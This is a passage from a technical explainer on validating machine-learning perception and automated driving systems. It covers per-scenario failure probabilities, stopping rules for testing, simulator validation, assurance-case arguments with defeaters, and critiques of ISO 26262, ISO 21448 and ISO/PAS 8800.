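The team keeps the total risk within the budget by limiting how much faster the car may go than the traffic beside it. They chose this limit because the fleet data show that obstacles of this kind usually come from a queue in the next lane. Two other remedies have serious drawbacks. Each sensor waits for several consistent readings before it reports an obstacle, and removing this delay would cause more false braking. Lowering the top speed would make the system unavailable too often.

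When the real software is ready, the team repeats some of the simulated encounters with the actual vehicle and compares the results. Werling and colleagues report that the Personal Pilot L3 is operating within the expected norms. They give no figures, so outsiders can judge BMW's method but cannot check the result.

### Failure probability per scenario

Zhao and colleagues propose a single figure for all scenarios, the probability θ that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from its real use. A failure can be a crash, a near miss or any other event the assessor chooses. The calculation is the same as for the stop-sign network's weighted miss rate, with scenario types in place of strata.

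Suppose fog occurs in 1% of scenarios, and the vehicle fails in 9% of the foggy scenarios and in one in 10,000 of the clear ones. The overall failure rate θ is then about one in 1,000, and fog accounts for about 90% of the failures. Halving the failure rate in fog would reduce θ by about 45%, while eliminating all failures in clear weather would reduce it by about 10%.

A random test of 1,000 scenarios would include only about ten in fog, and has a 41% chance of producing no failures in fog. Testing 500 foggy and 500 clear scenarios measures the risk in fog much better. But even if all 500 clear scenarios pass, the failure rate in clear weather could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Because 99% of scenarios are clear, this uncertainty alone is about six times the true value of θ. The team therefore needs extra tests in fog, because the car fails often there, and a very large number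 in clear weather, because most driving happens in it.

The result also depends on the frequencies. If fog occurs in 2% of scenarios instead of 1%, θ nearly doubles. Zhao and colleagues leave open how to estimate the frequencies and keep them up to date as roads change, what value of θ would be acceptable, and whether failures per trip would be a better measure. If a tester divides the same drive into twice as many scenarios, θ halves although the car is no safer. A limit on θ is therefore meaningful only with a fixed definition of a scenario.

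### When to stop testing

Many teams stop when their tests have covered every planned combination of conditions. Zhao and colleagues object that full coverage doesn't show how much risk remains. Coverage also depends on arbitrary choices. If a team tests one speed in each 10 km/h range, it has 100% coverage, but the same tests would cover only half of the ranges if each were 5 km/h wide.

In their view, the decision to stop should depend on how much remaining risk the assessors will accept. For a limit of one failure in 1,000 scenarios, the zero-failure formula requires 2,995 random scenarios without a failure. As in the statistical test of the component, a larger test can allow a few failures, provided the team sets the number of scenarios and the number of allowed failures in advance.

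A team that restarts its count after each failure can pass just by repeating the tests. Suppose it needs 59 passes in a row to show that the failure rate is below 5%. Even a vehicle whose failure rate stays at 5% will eventually pass 59 tests in a row, after about 390 tests on average.

### Random driving or chosen scenarios

Zhao and colleagues also compare two testing methods to see which leaves less risk after engineers correct the faults they find. In mile-based testing, the vehicle encounters scenarios as often as they occur in real use. In scenario-based testing, engineers choose the types of scenario and test each one.

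Here is an example with invented numbers, based on their model. Engineers distinguish 100 types of scenario and can run at most 10,000 tests. They either run 100 tests of each type or draw all 10,000 at random from real use. The car has one fault, which causes a failure in 1% of scenarios of a single type.

| Share of that type in real use | Failures per million scenarios before testing | Expected after random tests | Expected after chosen tests |
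|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 1% | 100 | 37 | 37 |
| 10% | 1,000 | less than 1 | 366 |

The chosen tests have a 63% chance of finding the fault, however common the scenario is. They are better than the other method for rare scenarios and worse for common ones, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better.

Counting the faults found can also be misleading. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused, on average, only one failure in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults hardly makes the software more reliable.

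Two assumptions limit the comparison. The first is that every failure counts equally, although a rare failure involving a child in the road may deserve more weight than a common scrape in a car park. The second is that each correction removes a fault completely and creates no new one, which retraining a network can't guarantee.

### What simulated scenarios add

The team runs most of the chosen scenarios in a simulator, so it needs to know whether the simulated failure rate applies to the road. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the two rates directly and accepting the simulator if its estimate lies within a tolerance ε of the road estimate with probability at least 1 − α.

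In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The calculated probability that the two rates agree within 2 percentage points is 83%, short of the required 95%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises that probability to 91%. The team then improves the simulator, which now produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and just passes. Finally, the team simulates 50,000 scenarios and gets a rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

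This narrow range applies to the simulator. The comparison allowed a difference of 2 percentage points, so the rate on the road could be between about 1% and 5%. The 500 road scenarios alone give a range of 1.8% to 5.0%, so the 50,000 simulated ones add very little to the claim about the road.

The method works even less well for rare failures. If a car has no crashes in 500 road scenarios and none in 2,000 simulated ones, the two rates agree, but both samples are too small to show how often the car crashes. Zhao and colleagues therefore regard a failed comparison as good evidence of a problem with the simulator or the road sample. To rely on a successful comparison, a team also needs evidence that the physical models are sound. It should also check an improved simulator against new road data, because adjusting the simulator to match the same 500 scenarios fits it to the test.

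A simulator can also match the failure rate in the road record while producing different failures. For example, the car might hit cyclists but never pedestrians in simulation, while the road record shows the reverse. The comparison of individual runs described earlier is therefore still necessary.

### Linking each requirement to its evidence

The safety case has to connect all these results in a single argument. Hawkins builds the argument in stages, starting with the safety requirements and then adding the machine learning requirements, the data, the choice of model and finally the verification results, so each part exists before the next stage begins.

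*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* uses the Assurance 2.0 method, which also records defeaters, the explicit counterarguments mentioned earlier. The top claim of its safety argument is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Nobody can test that directly, so the argument replaces it with the claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements. A side claim has to justify this replacement by showing that the requirements are complete and correct.

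For the stop-sign example, part of such an argument could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence from several levels | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The network finds signs in 95% of frames (SR1) | verification images, the same test on the vehicle computer, detection distances on the track | the misses are concentrated on a few signs |
| It rarely reports signs that don't exist (SR2) | images without signs, road drives with the brakes disconnected | the data contain no advertising boards with stop signs |
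| It places signs within 1.2 metres (SR3) | replayed drives past signs with measured positions, track tests | the error exceeds the limit at long range |
| It works in fog (MLR2) | haze test, recordings in real fog | the haze test covers only light fog at 80 metres |
| The car stops before the line | closed-loop simulation, timing on the HIL rig, track and road tests | the real delay is longer than the simulated one |

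When one claim in an argument only weakly supports the next, all the evidence for the first can be irrelevant to the second. Hawkins's argument is weak at the step from an mAP of 0.90 to the three safety requirements, and testing the mAP on another 10,000 images would not strengthen that step.

Tests, like sensors, can share a cause of error. Suppose the network passes in ordinary simulation, on the HIL rig and in a real car that brakes for virtual pedestrians. If the same graphics software draws the pedestrians in all three tests, a flaw in its images can affect every result. A reviewer should therefore note which tests share a simulator, a labelling team or a source of data, and count those tests as one source of evidence for any claim that depends on what they share.

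### When two levels disagree

Disagreements between test levels are normal. Open-loop and closed-loop tests of the same steering networks often gave different verdicts, and simulated runs differ from real ones. Averaging the conflicting results is usually a mistake.

Suppose the network misses 2 of 40,000 signs in the verification set, which shows at 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 6,000. The complete car then misses one sign in 60 approaches on the track. If the true miss rate were one in 5,000, the limit in the illustration, the chance of any miss in 60 approaches would be 1.2%, so the track result is strong evidence that something is different there. But if the team pools the results, it has 3 misses in 40,060 trials, and the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is still just below one in 5,000, so the car would pass despite the evidence from the track.

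The team should instead look for the cause:

1. Check that both tests used the same software version, the same conditions and the same definition of a miss.
2. Replay the sensor data from the failed run through the network alone. If the network misses the sign again, the verification set probably lacks something that was present on the track. If it finds the sign, the fault is more likely to be in the timing, the tracking or the brakes.
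3. Enter the measured speeds, positions and delays into the simulator. If the simulated car stops, the simulator probably leaves out something important.
4. Record the failure as a defeater, and restrict or withdraw the claim until somebody has explained it.
5. After the correction, repeat every test whose result the change could affect.

A disagreement in the other direction also needs an explanation. The network may fail its requirement in fog while the car stops at every sign in the foggy track tests. The map may have supplied the signs the network missed. The team can rely on the map for this only if the argument includes it, along with evidence of how often the map and the camera miss the same sign. Alternatively, the track tests may have been too few or too easy.

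Results from customers' cars can also contradict the earlier evidence. Werling and colleagues give the example of a team that analyses every emergency manoeuvre in the fleet around the clock. If incidents cluster on a stretch of road, the manufacturer switches the function off there. The claim then covers only the roads where the evidence still supports it.

### Who sets the limit for the component?

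The argument for a component needs a number, such as the 95% in SR1, derived from the acceptable risk for the vehicle. Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that developers already have this number from their work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. In their view, neither standard explains how to derive it for a Level 3 vehicle. According to them, developers following ISO 26262 are expected to correct every error they find, which is impossible for a perception component that occasionally fails although nothing is broken. ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle's acceptable risk down to its components, but Werling and colleagues consider it vague about the method.

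ISO 21448 helps developers set a limit for the vehicle. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that developers choose a reason why a risk is acceptable, such as that the system reduces the overall risk or is as safe as a comparable existing system. They derive an acceptance criterion from that reason, then choose tests and targets that can show whether the vehicle meets the criterion. This process does not yet give a limit for the camera.

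One defense of ISO/PAS 8800 is that, according to Abbaspour and colleagues, it recommends deriving the requirements for an AI system from several sources rather than from a single number set at a higher level. These sources include the safety requirements allocated to the system, analyses of the system itself and weaknesses discovered in operation. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) stresses that developers need repeated feedback between the AI system and the vehicle around it. If the network can't reach 95%, for example, the vehicle's engineers can add a sensor or lower the speed. But feedback can only correct an existing limit, so the team still needs a method for deriving the first one.

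In his example, Hawkins takes the permissible number of missed stop signs from an ISO 26262 analysis that he doesn't show. The choice of standard is also surprising, since ISO 21448 is the standard that covers misses by a network that isn't broken.

The criticism matters less for driver assistance, where an attentive driver can correct many errors. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours. A team can show that the system meets this limit by driving it on the road for about 3,000 hours without a failure, so the team doesn't need to divide the limit among the components.

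For Level 3 and above, the criticism seems justified, although BMW's framework shows that a breakdown is possible for a car that stays in its lane in motorway traffic jams. A robotaxi in a city meets far more kinds of scenario, and each one needs its own model, data and search for common causes. *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning*, an undated abstract by Fränzle, proposes a related approach that combines statistical guarantees for the learned parts with the system's architecture and the physical limits of the driving situation.

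The standards also give little credit for redundancy. ISO 26262 allows engineers to develop redundant parts to a lower integrity level only if each part meets the original safety requirement by itself. A camera that occasionally misses an obstacle doesn't meet it, so in the blocked-lane example all three sensor channels keep the full level. Werling and colleagues would like a revised standard to link integrity levels to failure probabilities, as the general industrial standard IEC 61508 already does. Until the standards provide that link, an assessor should ask the manufacturer for the calculation from injuries per hour to each component's limit, including the evidence for every assumption of independence.
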